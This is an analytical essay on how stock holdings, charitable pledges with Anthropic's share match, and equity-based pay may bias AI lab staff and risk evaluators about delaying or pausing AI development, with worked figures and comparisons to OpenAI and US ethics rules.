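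The S&P 500 will take longer to add Anthropic. Zoller (2026), in *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus*, explains that the index requires twelve months of trading and a profit both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.29 billion for the third quarter of 2026. For at least a year, then, an Anthropic engineer can own an S&P 500 fund that holds no Anthropic shares directly.

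Even in the indexes that include Anthropic, its weight will usually start small. Most index providers count only the shares that the public can trade, about 6% of the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*. The 980 million shares in the listing were worth about $119 billion at the 3 December closing price of $121.04. That would be less than 0.2% of an index the size of the S&P 500, which was worth roughly $65 trillion in late November. If the index counted the whole company, which MarketWatch valued at $1.58 trillion, Anthropic's weight would be about 2.4%. Once the lock-ups have expired, Anthropic staff can therefore expect something closer to the earlier example, in which the fund had 2% of its money in the engineer's employer.

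The Nasdaq-100 is a poor choice for an Anthropic evaluator because it is concentrated in technology companies and uses a more generous weighting formula for companies with few tradable shares. JPMorgan still expects Anthropic's initial weight to be limited, but estimates that funds tracking the index will need to buy about $12.7 billion of the stock, according to CNA's *Anthropic seen joining Nasdaq 100 in annual reshuffle, J.P. Morgan says*. Purchases by all index funds could exceed $19 billion in the first month, according to an estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*. Some staff will therefore sell shares to index funds and then buy back a tiny part of them by investing in those funds.

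Index funds also own Anthropic indirectly, because several of their largest holdings have invested in it. In March 2025 The New York Times reported from court filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced investments of up to $10 billion from Nvidia and up to $5 billion from Microsoft. Later share sales will have changed these stakes. If Google's parent, Alphabet, still owned 14%, its holding would be worth about $221 billion, and $10 million in an S&P 500 fund would include about $34,000 of Anthropic through Alphabet. A 20% fall in Anthropic's shares would then cost the engineer about $7,000. The fund also gives her a small interest in OpenAI, her employer's main rival, because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025.

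These indirect stakes are too small to influence many people, but the investors behind them have more at stake in AI companies' spending. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, and Nvidia makes chips for the whole industry. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, according to Mills. If Anthropic paused alone, its rivals might buy the chips it no longer needed. If the whole industry paused, no rival would buy them, so the suppliers could easily lose more of their value than the labs.

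### Portfolios with less AI in them

An evaluator who wants to reduce this exposure can start with an equal-weighted index fund, which puts the same amount into every company. The 41 companies on Bianco's list would make up only about 8% of an equal-weighted S&P 500. If an industry-wide pause cut their share prices by 15%, she would lose about $123,000 on $10 million, a sixth of the loss on the ordinary index.

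Funds that exclude the technology sector can still hold large AI companies. An S&P 500 fund without that sector leaves out Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia but keeps Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, because the index provider puts those three in other sectors. Foreign shares don't avoid AI entirely either, since Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips. For large sums, an investment manager can buy the shares in an index individually and skip any company on a list. The employer could supply that list so that each evaluator doesn't have to decide what counts as an AI company.

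No list of companies exposed to AI will be complete. The Reuters report *AI selloff has investors scrambling to measure their true exposure*, published by CNA, describes an investment strategist's surprise that the wedding retailer David's Bridal planned to take its AI planning business public. In 2026, PGIM, which manages nearly $1 trillion of bonds and loans, began checking each one for indirect exposure to AI. But an evaluator doesn't need a perfect list. If the list removes 90% of the $730,000 she could lose in an industry-wide pause, the remaining $73,000 is unlikely to affect her judgement much.

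Adding bonds also reduces exposure to AI companies. A group of 52 AI-related companies made up 38.5% of large pension funds' listed shares in June 2026, but AI-focused companies were only 9% to 11% of the funds' total assets, excluding debt and private investments, according to CNA. Bonds can carry AI risk too, because AI companies have borrowed heavily. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, issued notes in April that traded near 72 cents on the dollar in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing*. Short-term US government debt avoids that risk and is almost as neutral as cash.

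To stay neutral, staff would have to hold no AI shares and miss the gains if AI makes its owners rich. People who work at AI companies often expect those gains, so many would see this as a large sacrifice. The new Anthropic employee who planned to accept his equity already owned other AI-related stocks. A critic replied that people who assess risk should ideally sell those as well, but was much more concerned about stock in an employee's own company.

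US ethics rules for government officials draw a similar line between broad funds and sector funds. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. Under an exemption in 5 CFR 2640.201, an official may own any amount of a diversified fund and still work on matters that affect the companies in it. To work on a matter that affects companies in one sector, an official may own no more than $50,000 of funds that specialise in that sector, counting those of a spouse and minor children. An official deciding whether AI companies must pause could therefore keep $10 million in an S&P 500 fund but not in an AI fund.

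The rule depends on whether a fund has a stated policy of concentrating on an industry, and an S&P 500 fund has none. But by Bianco's count, $10 million in that fund includes about $4.9 million of AI-related companies, nearly a hundred times the limit for sector funds. An AI company could write a better rule for its own staff by counting the AI holdings in each fund. A $50,000 limit on those holdings would be too strict, since an employee would reach it with about $103,000 in an S&P 500 fund. A more practical rule would let evaluators own ordinary index funds and require low-AI portfolios only of leaders and staff who advise governments, because those two groups have the most influence over whether the whole industry slows down.

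## Pledging stock to charity

An evaluator who gives her stock away doesn't need to find a portfolio without AI companies, because any gain goes to charity. Anthropic encourages staff to commit part of their stock through a donation pledge, and it adds its own shares when they give. Those extra shares can make the stock price matter more to an employee who cares about the charity.

### From pledge to grant

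Suppose the engineer with $10 million of Anthropic stock joined early and pledges half of it, and Anthropic promises to donate three shares for each one she gives. She still owns the $5 million of pledged shares until she donates them, which she can't do until they have vested and the lock-up allows it. Many employees will have to wait until spring 2027 to donate most of their shares, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. When she transfers the shares, Anthropic adds $15 million in stock.

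An engineer who pledges stock will probably transfer it to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds gifts until the donor recommends where to send the money. Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. The charity legally owns the shares once it receives them, so the engineer can't take them back. She gets her tax deduction straight away but can wait years before recommending a grant, because US law sets no minimum yearly payout for these accounts.

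The table follows the $5 million she pledges.

| Stage | Who owns the shares | Engineer's loss if the price falls 2% | Her causes' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | The engineer | $100,000 | Zero |
| After the pledge | The engineer | Zero, if she keeps her promise | $400,000 |
| After the transfer and match | The donor-advised fund | Zero | $400,000 |
| After the sale | Outside investors | Zero | Zero |
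| After the grant | Outside investors | Zero | Zero |

Her causes depend on Anthropic's share price until the fund sells the shares. If the fund gives the shares to another charity instead, that charity takes on the exposure. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei holds proxies to vote 4,621,120 Anthropic shares owned by donor-advised funds. The shares were worth $384 million at the listing price, so a 2% fall would cost the charities that eventually receive the money about $7.7 million. Donor-advised funds can also buy stock. A fund set up by Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing.

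Funds have had good reason to hold their shares so far. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share for Anthropic stock in March 2025, according to the news site Protos. A charity that sold at that price would have missed a nearly fifteenfold rise by the time the company listed.

Donating shares also saves tax. If the engineer paid $1 a share for her $5 million of stock, selling it would cost her about $1.2 million in federal tax and leave $3.8 million to give. If she gave the shares to a donor-advised fund instead, the fund would pay no tax on the sale and have the full $5 million, 31% more. Experts put the advantage at up to 40%, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, probably because they included state taxes. If she has held the shares for more than a year, she can also deduct their full value from her taxable income. The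 deduction can't exceed 30% of her income in one year, but she can carry the rest forward for five years. Donating newly delivered RSU shares would save her much less tax, because they have hardly any gain to tax.

These rules can lead people who plan to give to take on more employer stock. An Anthropic employee who has helped colleagues plan their donations believes that many of them sold shares in earlier company buybacks and used the cash to buy more stock by exercising options. This could greatly increase what they could donate later if the share price rose.

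### Anthropic's match

Anthropic matches gifts of vested stock with Class N shares, which carry no vote until the holder sells them. Under the prospectus wording that Protos quotes, staff with offer letters dated 17 May 2024 or later get "one non-voting share for each donated share equivalent", and earlier staff get three. According to the employee who helped colleagues plan their giving, the 3-to-1 match covers up to 50% of an early employee's equity and the 1-to-1 match up to 25% of a later employee's. With the match included, charities can therefore receive shares worth up to twice an early employee's entire holding, or half of a later employee's.

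Anthropic owed about $2 billion in matching shares for gifts that staff made in August 2026, and it paid in October with about 28 million Class N shares. It has reserved more than 550 million shares, about 3% of the company, for pledges that staff made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion, at a price of about $95 a share. At the listing price of $83, the same shares would be worth about $20 billion and $46 billion.

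TechCrunch's figures imply that staff have pledged about 240 million shares with an average match of 2.3 to 1, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must belong to early employees on the 3-to-1 terms. The pledges are large for charity, but they have removed little of the workforce's personal stake in the share price as a whole. Employees' options and RSUs cover about 2.8 billion shares, so the pledges equal less than 9% of those, and staff also own other shares outright.

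Accounts conflict on whether staff can back out. One employee describes a pledge of half their equity as legally binding, while UA.News notes that the total depends on whether staff keep their commitments. The prospectus resolves part of the conflict, because Anthropic owes matching shares only for shares that staff actually donate. Until they donate, they have only promised stock they still own. That promise may be an enforceable contract, as the employee believes, but still lead to no donation if, for example, the person who made it leaves before the stock vests. The matching rule doesn't settle whether Anthropic would sue someone who refused to give.

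Class E shares give employees votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits, and thezvi reports that the votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock each employee has pledged. The Class E shares expire along with the founders' special share. An engineer who pledged 60,000 shares would have about twelve times as many votes as a newer colleague who pledged 5,000. A risk evaluator paid in cash would have few or none, so a company that copied this system would need another way to give her a say.

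### The founders and the company's own fund

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The Associated Press reports that this comes to $112 billion at the listing price. Commenters on a forum for effective altruists, who try to give where money does the most good, have pointed out that these promises aren't legally binding, so the founders could reduce or indefinitely postpone them.

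One sceptic on the forum offered to bet at even odds that Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. The bet would be a poor test of his sincerity, because the lock-up covers most of the founders' stock until later that year. How much he gives in the two or three years after the lock-up ends will be a better test.

A founder who keeps his promise will still have a large personal stake. Each founder has about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share, and would keep $4 billion and give away the rest. A 2% fall in the share price would cost him $80 million and his causes about $320 million.

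Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, to a Public Benefit Fund. According to The New Indian Express, the company counts roughly a fifth of its shares as dedicated to the public benefit, including the founders' pledges and the staff match. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum portion of its assets each year or publish tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its equity for lobbying or political donations.

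UA.News reports that the fund's stake could grow by another two percentage points if the share price passes about $124.50. That would add about 340 million shares, worth $42 billion at that price. On 3 December the stock closed at $121.04, less than 3% below the threshold. An employee who wants the fund to grow therefore has a reason to dislike a delay that would lower the price when it is close to the threshold, though the fund would lose little if the price passed it a few months later.

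### How a match changes an employee's interest in the price

Before the engineer pledges, a 2% fall in the share price costs her $200,000. If she pledges half her stock with a 3-to-1 match, she keeps $5 million and her causes are due $20 million, so the same fall costs her $100,000 and her causes $400,000. Whether she then cares less about the price depends on how much she values money for those causes. If she values a charity dollar at 25 cents of her own money, the causes' loss counts as $100,000 to her, and the fall matters as much as losing $200,000 herself, the same as before. If she values it at 50 cents, the fall matters as much as losing $300,000.

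A later employee with $10 million of stock can get a 1-to-1 match on a quarter of it. The table compares the two schemes with a gift that the employer doesn't match.

| Pledge from $10 million of stock | Stock she keeps | Due to charity | Her loss from a 2% fall | Charity's loss | Her concern grows if she values a charity dollar above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, unmatched | $5 million | $5 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1.00 |
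| Half, matched 3-to-1 | $5 million | $20 million | $100,000 | $400,000 | $0.25 |
| A quarter, matched 1-to-1 | $7.5 million | $5 million | $150,000 | $100,000 | $0.50 |

The threshold depends only on the match:

threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + matching shares per donated share)

Pledging a larger part of her stock makes the change in her concern bigger, but it doesn't move the threshold.

Most people who choose to pledge are probably above the threshold. With a 3-to-1 match, the engineer gives up $1 of stock so that charity gets $4. That is a good deal for her only if she values a charity dollar at 25 cents or more, and at any higher value the pledge makes her care more about the share price. People who pledge mainly for their reputation, or because their colleagues did, may be below the threshold, in which case the pledge makes them care less about the share price.

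Taxes make pledging attractive to more people but don't change this conclusion. If the engineer's shares cost her almost nothing and she pays the top federal rates, selling $1 of stock leaves her 76 cents. If she donates it instead, a full deduction saves her up to 35 cents, so the gift costs her about 41 cents and charity still gets $4. Pledging is therefore worthwhile if she values a charity dollar at roughly 10 cents or more. That is also the new, lower threshold above which pledging makes her care more about the share price, because her tax saving also depends on what the shares are worth when she gives them.

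Very wealthy people are more likely to be above the threshold. A founder with $4 billion left can hardly spend another $1 million on himself, and he may value it more if it goes to a charity. Even his unmatched 80% pledge might then make him care more about the share price. A risk evaluator with $10 million of stock might have a 40% chance of delaying a release by giving a warning. With no pledge, she expects the warning to cost her $80,000. If she pledges half her stock with a 3-to-1 match, she expects it to cost her $40,000 and her causes $160,000.

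### The case for pledging

Caring more about the share price doesn't necessarily make someone more willing to risk other people's lives. An engineer who cares a lot about charity probably also cares a lot about the people a dangerous model could harm. Suppose a delay would cost her chosen charity $400,000, and the charity saves one life for every $5,000 it receives. That money could save 80 people. But if the delay reduced the chance of an accident killing a million people by one in 10,000, it would save 100 people on average. If she applied her charitable principles consistently, she would support the delay.

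But she would have to estimate that one-in-10,000 reduction herself, and her hopes for the share price could bias her estimate. A charitable motive for wanting a high price may be harder to guard against than a selfish one, because she has no reason to be ashamed of it.

There is still a strong argument for pledges, because they could pay for a great deal of useful work. The new Anthropic employee who planned to accept his equity thought many effective altruists should be glad that some staff, including leaders and safety researchers, had accepted theirs, though he said this depended on how much they gave and to whom. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism.

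An investor who funds AI safety work with his returns from AI companies has made a related argument for owning the stock. His wealth rises when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks the world most needs his donations. The argument makes sense if the alternative to fast progress is slow progress, with less danger to address. It is much weaker if the alternative is an industry-wide pause, which would reduce his wealth just as safety researchers gained time to use his money.

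Some critics worry more about timing. One complained that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with the money from an earlier buyback. The employee who had helped colleagues with their planning replied that staff had already done some very substantial things, most of them still confidential, and that he expected the benefits to grow over time. The critic still urged them to hurry, because being a rich philanthropist would be pointless if the world was destroyed before the money was spent. Outsiders can't yet judge the employee's claim, but they can see that the August gifts were real transfers. The matching shares for those gifts came to only about a twentieth of the number Anthropic has reserved for other pledges.

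### What colleagues' pledges add

The Anthropic employee who said he didn't notice his equity affecting him also argued that his pledge hardly changed his interest in the company's success, because colleagues with far more stock planned to support much the same causes. He thought that even without his own stock, he would have had 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to do well.

His arithmetic is plausible. TechCrunch estimates that staff pledges and matching shares are worth about $76 billion. If 2% of that were due to the engineer's favourite causes, they would have $1.5 billion coming, and a 2% fall in its value would cost them about $30 million. Her own pledge would add $400,000 to the loss, a little over 1% of the total.

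The argument is a better defence of his own pledge than of the programme. If he is right, paying an evaluator in cash would leave nearly all of her charitable interest unchanged, because it comes from her colleagues' stock. Anthropic could reduce that interest by changing the match for everyone, but no single employee can do much about it. People may also care less about money that others control. An engineer who has chosen the recipients, talked to them and promised them $20 million will probably care more about a loss to them than about a much larger loss spread across her colleagues' accounts.

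He had also considered irrevocably committing all his equity to charity, or never taking possession of it. He thought the main benefit would be that the public could see at least one employee without this financial bias, and he didn't expect it to change his judgement much. Donating the equity would have shown outsiders that he couldn't profit personally, but a 3-to-1 match on half of it would have given his causes an even larger stake in the stock price.

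### Safety groups that depend on AI stock

Charities have begun planning for the money before most of it has arrived. KSL reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of global health, animal welfare and AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. In July it raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared to supply many more of the mobile phones recipients need to get its payments.

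A safety group could come to depend on the same wealth. Suppose it spends $10 million a year and gets $6 million of that from donor-advised funds that still hold Anthropic stock. If an industry-wide pause cut the stock's price by 15%, as in the earlier example, and the funds reduced their grants in proportion, the group would lose $900,000 a year. If it campaigned for the pause and succeeded, it might then have to lay off several of its own staff.

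If the funds sold the shares as soon as they received them, the group would no longer lose money when the price fell, but it would still have reason to please its donors. Many of them work at Anthropic, and their views on which research is useful or which criticism is fair will partly reflect that. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". She was warning that other causes could lose out, but a safety group could likewise spend more on technical research that Anthropic's staff admire and less on campaigns against the company.

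The match could reinforce that shift. It covers gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, which US tax law bars from supporting political candidates and allows to do only limited lobbying. The employee who pledged half his equity now thinks the pledge may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good even without the tax advantages and the match. Someone who thinks the best way to reduce AI risk is to elect politicians who will regulate the industry must give up three matching shares for every share she spends on elections.

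Having many donors gives charities some protection. If hundreds of employees recommend grants separately, a group that offends one of them can approach another. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's leading donors, went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud. But Anthropic employees are less independent of each other than unrelated donors are, because a fall in Anthropic's stock would affect all their accounts at once.

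Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting from it personally, but the non-profit will still gain or lose with Anthropic as long as it keeps the stock.

### Donating shares at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff have had far fewer chances to give their stock away, and they needed the company's approval to transfer it. When OpenAI held a tender offer in 2024, managers told staff to expect a chance to donate soon afterwards, but the company postponed donations indefinitely, according to NBC Los Angeles. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to keep its shareholder list well managed and know who was on it.

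OpenAI allowed stock donations in 2021 and 2022, and again in November 2025, about 18 months late, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Staff had little time to decide how much to give, although the company advised them to consult a tax or financial adviser. A unit of stock was then worth about $483, compared with about $430 in a recent tender offer. The delay increased the value of some gifts, but it also left people exposed to price changes in stock they had wanted to give away.

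Storyboard18 lists donation matching among the ways rivals such as Anthropic attract staff, which suggests that OpenAI did not offer it. If so, donating stock makes an OpenAI employee care less about the share price, as long as she values a dollar for charity less than a dollar for herself. OpenAI's less generous arrangement would then reduce the conflict of interest more than matching would, at least for staff it allows to donate. But the non-profit that controls OpenAI held 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion after the restructuring in October 2025. An employee who cares about the non-profit's work has a charitable reason to want a high share price even if she has donated nothing.

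### A match that doesn't follow the share price

Anthropic could keep its match but give donors less reason to worry about the stock by fixing the match in dollars when an employee makes her pledge. The engineer's causes would then be due her $5 million of shares plus a fixed $15 million in cash. A 2% fall in the stock would cost them $100,000 instead of $400,000, and she would care more about the price than she did before pledging only if she valued a charity's dollar above her own. For 100 evaluators with the same pledge, Anthropic would have to set aside $1.5 billion, about 1% of its cash and short-term investments.

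Some donors would dislike this, because a rising share price would no longer increase the match. Anthropic could instead keep matching in shares, on the condition that the donor-advised fund sells everything as soon as the lock-up allows. The pledged and matching shares total about 800 million, not far short of the 980 million sold in the listing, so the funds would have to spread their sales over many months. The 100 evaluators' gifts would total only about 24 million shares, which the funds could sell much sooner.

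## Recruiting and keeping staff when rivals offer stock

Anthropic's stock helps it hire in several ways, including through its donation match. A stock grant attracts people who think the company will do well, gives them a reason to stay until it vests, and makes them richer if the company does do well. A lab that paid in cash would have to offer these people something else or fail to hire or keep some of them.

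A lab that pays in cash or diversified assets instead of its own stock probably wouldn't have to worry about how hard its staff work. Oyer and Schaefer (2005), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested three reasons for granting options widely: to motivate staff, to attract people who suit the company, and to keep them. Using three sources of data on middle managers' options, they calculated whether each reason could explain the size of the grants companies made. They rejected motivation as an explanation and found the other two consistent with the data.

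Stock gives an engineer at a large AI lab almost no reason to work late but a substantial reason to dislike delays. If an engineer with $10 million of Anthropic stock does extra work that makes the company worth $1 million more, her shares gain about $7. A delay that lowers the share price by 2% costs her $200,000.

### What a grant turned out to be worth

Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in March 2025 with a $600,000 stock grant, valued at the $5.61 a share that investors paid that month. The grant would cover about 107,000 shares, worth $8.9 million at the November 2026 listing price of $83. A colleague who took $600,000 in cash would have only about $700,000 by then, even if he received it all on his first day and earned 10% a year on it.

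The table repeats the calculation for later grants of $600,000, using the share prices that Protos collected from funding rounds and the prospectus. The last two columns use the lowest price since the listing and the closing price on 3 December.

| Date of grant | Share price | Value at $83 | Value at $73.85 | Value at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $8.9 million | $7.9 million | $12.9 million |
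| September 2025 | $14.10 | $3.5 million | $3.1 million | $5.2 million |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $1.9 million | $1.7 million | $2.8 million |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $846,000 | $752,000 | $1.2 million |
| End of September 2026 | $71.43 | $697,000 | $620,000 | $1.0 million |
| Listing, November 2026 | $83.00 | $600,000 | $534,000 | $875,000 |

These figures are only a rough guide to what staff received. Private companies often value employees' shares below the price investors pay, because investors' shares usually carry extra rights. The $600,000 may therefore have bought more than 107,000 shares. But a four-year grant from March 2025 would be less than half vested by the listing. If it vested in equal monthly amounts, the researcher would own $3.7 million of stock and have $5.2 million still to earn, all before tax.

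The share price has also swung sharply since the listing. It reached $115.10 on the first day, 19 November (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*), and closed that day at $97.17 (Mint, *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*). On 24 November it closed below the listing price for the first time, at $81.91 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*). It fell as low as $73.85 the next day and then climbed to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA. The March 2025 grant would have lost $4.4 million between the first day's high and the low six days later, then gained $5.2 million in just over a week, whereas cash would have avoided both swings.

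Nobody could have known in March 2025 that the stock would rise nearly fifteenfold, and if Anthropic had failed, the colleague with cash would have been better off. A recruit deciding today also faces much longer odds of such a gain. For a grant at $83 to do as well, Anthropic would have to be worth about $22 trillion, a third of the value of the S&P 500 in late November. Its valuation is already about 40 times its sales over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Even at 20 times sales, a $22 trillion valuation would require annual sales of $1.1 trillion, nearly 30 times as much as now.

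But recruits may still judge an offer by what happened to earlier ones, and a lab that pays cash can't point to large gains on stock it granted. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reports that $100,000 of Anthropic stock granted in 2023 had become about $23 million on paper by August 2026, without accounting for dilution or limits on selling.

The listing has weakened one of stock's attractions, because anyone can now buy Anthropic shares without working there. But a grant still has an advantage over buying shares with each year's salary, because it fixes the number of shares for four years. If the price doubles soon after a $4 million grant, the researcher will receive shares worth $8 million, while a colleague on $1 million a year in cash has to buy at the higher price. If the price halves, the researcher can look for a new job whose grant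 uses current prices. Since she benefits fully from a rise but can avoid part of a fall, the grant is somewhat more attractive than $4 million in cash paid over the same period.

### Cautious recruits and confident ones

Stock is also worth less to a cautious employee than to the investors who buy it. *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (Hall and Murphy, 2002) models executives who dislike risk and already have much of their wealth in their employer's stock. It calculates how much guaranteed cash would be worth as much to them as a grant of options. The amount is generally less than the options cost the company, because the executives can't spread the risk across many companies as outside investors can.

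The same method works for an ordinary stock grant. Suppose a recruit has $1 million in savings and an offer of $4 million of stock, which is equally likely to end up worth $7 million or $1 million. She will finish with either $8 million or $2 million. With a standard textbook level of risk aversion, the guaranteed wealth she would accept instead is given by

1 ÷ guaranteed wealth = average of (1 ÷ final wealth)

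which comes to $3.2 million. She would therefore swap the $4 million of stock for $2.2 million in cash. A lab that offered her $3 million in cash would save $1 million and still please her more than one offering the stock.

The answer changes if she is confident about the company. If she thinks the good outcome has an 80% chance, the stock is worth $4 million in cash to her. At 90%, it is worth about $5.2 million. So a cash offer of $4 million will attract people who are unsure about the lab's prospects, while the most confident will go to a rival that pays in stock.

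Recruits with more savings can bear more risk. One with $10 million in a diversified fund prefers the stock to $4 million in cash if she thinks the good outcome has more than about a 61% chance. Cash therefore appeals less to people who are already rich, unless their wealth is in the same company's stock.

Employees tend to have more confidence in their employer's stock after it has done well. Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, found that employees put about 10% of their discretionary retirement contributions into company stock at firms whose shares had performed worst over the previous ten years, and about 40% at firms whose shares had performed best. The larger allocations didn't predict better returns.

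Bergman and Jenter (2007) modeled how employers respond to such optimism in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*. In their model, a company can save money by paying optimistic staff in options only if staff prefer those options to shares they could buy themselves, or if the market also overprices the shares. They found that companies granted more options to ordinary staff when the staff were likely to be too optimistic. Past share returns were an important sign of this optimism, but a company whose stock has risen sharply may also grant more options because it is growing fast and competing harder for staff.

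Still, an AI lab whose stock has risen fifteenfold in 20 months is the kind of employer the theory describes. If it switched to cash, it would lose the saving from paying in stock and would have to pay the most to keep its most optimistic staff. Those may also be the people whose judgement of a new model most needs checking, so their departure could bring some benefit for safety as well as harm.

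### Holding people until they vest

The researcher who joined in March 2025 had $5.2 million of unvested stock when Anthropic listed, and a rival that wanted to hire her would have to replace it. If she had instead been promised $600,000 in cash, paid in instalments over four years, the rival would have had to replace only $350,000. Cash instalments can help keep staff, but stock is much more effective after its price rises, and this advantage costs the employer nothing at the time of the grant.

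Stock options may keep staff only temporarily. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied employee turnover at US companies that made large option grants to ordinary staff. Turnover fell in the years after a grant, and the study used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, which change how much an employee would lose by leaving, to check that the options were the cause. But in the third year after the grant year, turnover rose by about as much as it had fallen in total until then, so the options had mostly delayed departures.

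A lab that expects the next three years to decide the race might pay a lot for such a delay. But the finding also means that a cash-paying lab might lose people sooner without losing many more in the end. Anthropic will probably see departures in 2027 whatever it does about future pay, because the lock-up will end and many staff will be rich enough to leave.

Using unvested pay to retain staff also creates a safety problem. The unvested $5.2 million that stops the researcher from joining a rival would also make her afraid of being dismissed, unless the company promised to let dismissed staff keep it.

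### The talent market of 2025 and 2026

A lab that pays in cash would have to compete with rivals offering unusually large stock grants. OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million per employee was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies before they listed, and seven times Google's in 2003, after inflation, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. OpenAI also set aside about $50 billion of stock for staff, a tenth of the company, on top of $80 billion it had already issued, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program*. In response to the same competition, it paid one-off bonuses in August 2025 and decided to let new hires start vesting immediately.

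Meta led the competition on pay in 2025, reportedly offering one researcher, the co-founder of a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers, $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*). Meta is too large for its shares to multiply as a start-up's can, so it attracted people with the size of its offers. A cash-paying lab could do the same for a few people, at great expense.

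Large offers didn't keep everyone. According to Ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI*, Meta hired Andrew Tulloch with a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion, but he left within a year, after waiting for the company to launch its new models. Exame reports that several of Meta's other expensive recruits also left soon after joining. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded, and soon returned to OpenAI. She had said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role.

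When Meta offered several Anthropic employees tens of millions of dollars, Amodei told staff that he wouldn't match the offers because rewarding a few people would be unfair to the rest, and many reportedly stayed, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*. The people who stayed also kept their stock, and a stake worth $5 million at the March 2025 price was worth $74 million at the listing. A lab that didn't offer stock would be a better test of whether a mission alone can retain staff.

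Researchers care about more than pay. Those in Exame's account cite computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that people accept salaries about 20% lower for industry research jobs that allow publication than for comparable jobs that forbid it. At $1.5 million a year, that would make permission to publish worth $300,000, though the percentage may not hold for salaries that high. Giving risk evaluators a right to publish would also make it harder for the company to suppress a worrying result.

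Trading firms hire machine-learning specialists without offering a stake in a fast-growing AI company. First-year packages for new PhDs typically run from $450,000 to $650,000 and can reach $800,000, according to a recruiter cited in The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*. One of them, G-Research, also offers university-style research groups and a lot of computing power. But these firms are struggling to compete with the prospect of a windfall at AI labs and with the labs' prestige, which a lab that paid in cash would still have. Some trading firms now fund academic research to attract people.

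It could also pay sooner. Some researchers told reporters they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over parts of their work, and they want to be financially secure before then. Someone with that worry would probably prefer $1 million this year to a promise of stock in 2029.

### Who would leave, and who would stay

A lab without stock might lose the people who came for money and keep those who came for safety. Amodei has worried about that mixture of motives. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic now asks some applicants how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. One applicant wrote on an anonymous forum that he had admitted he wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

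Such a question is a weak test because most applicants can guess what the interviewer hopes to hear, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. An employer would learn more from seeing someone take a job without stock, but what it learned would depend on how much cash the lab paid.

If the cash is worth as much as the stock, accepting it requires no sacrifice. The lab will then attract people who dislike risk or doubt its prospects, and these people don't necessarily care about safety. A researcher who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has reason to fear it and to want the stock, while one who thinks AI is overhyped has reason to prefer cash and little reason to worry about an AI catastrophe. A cash-paying lab might therefore drive away some of the people who take the danger most seriously, including those who want stock so that they can donate it.

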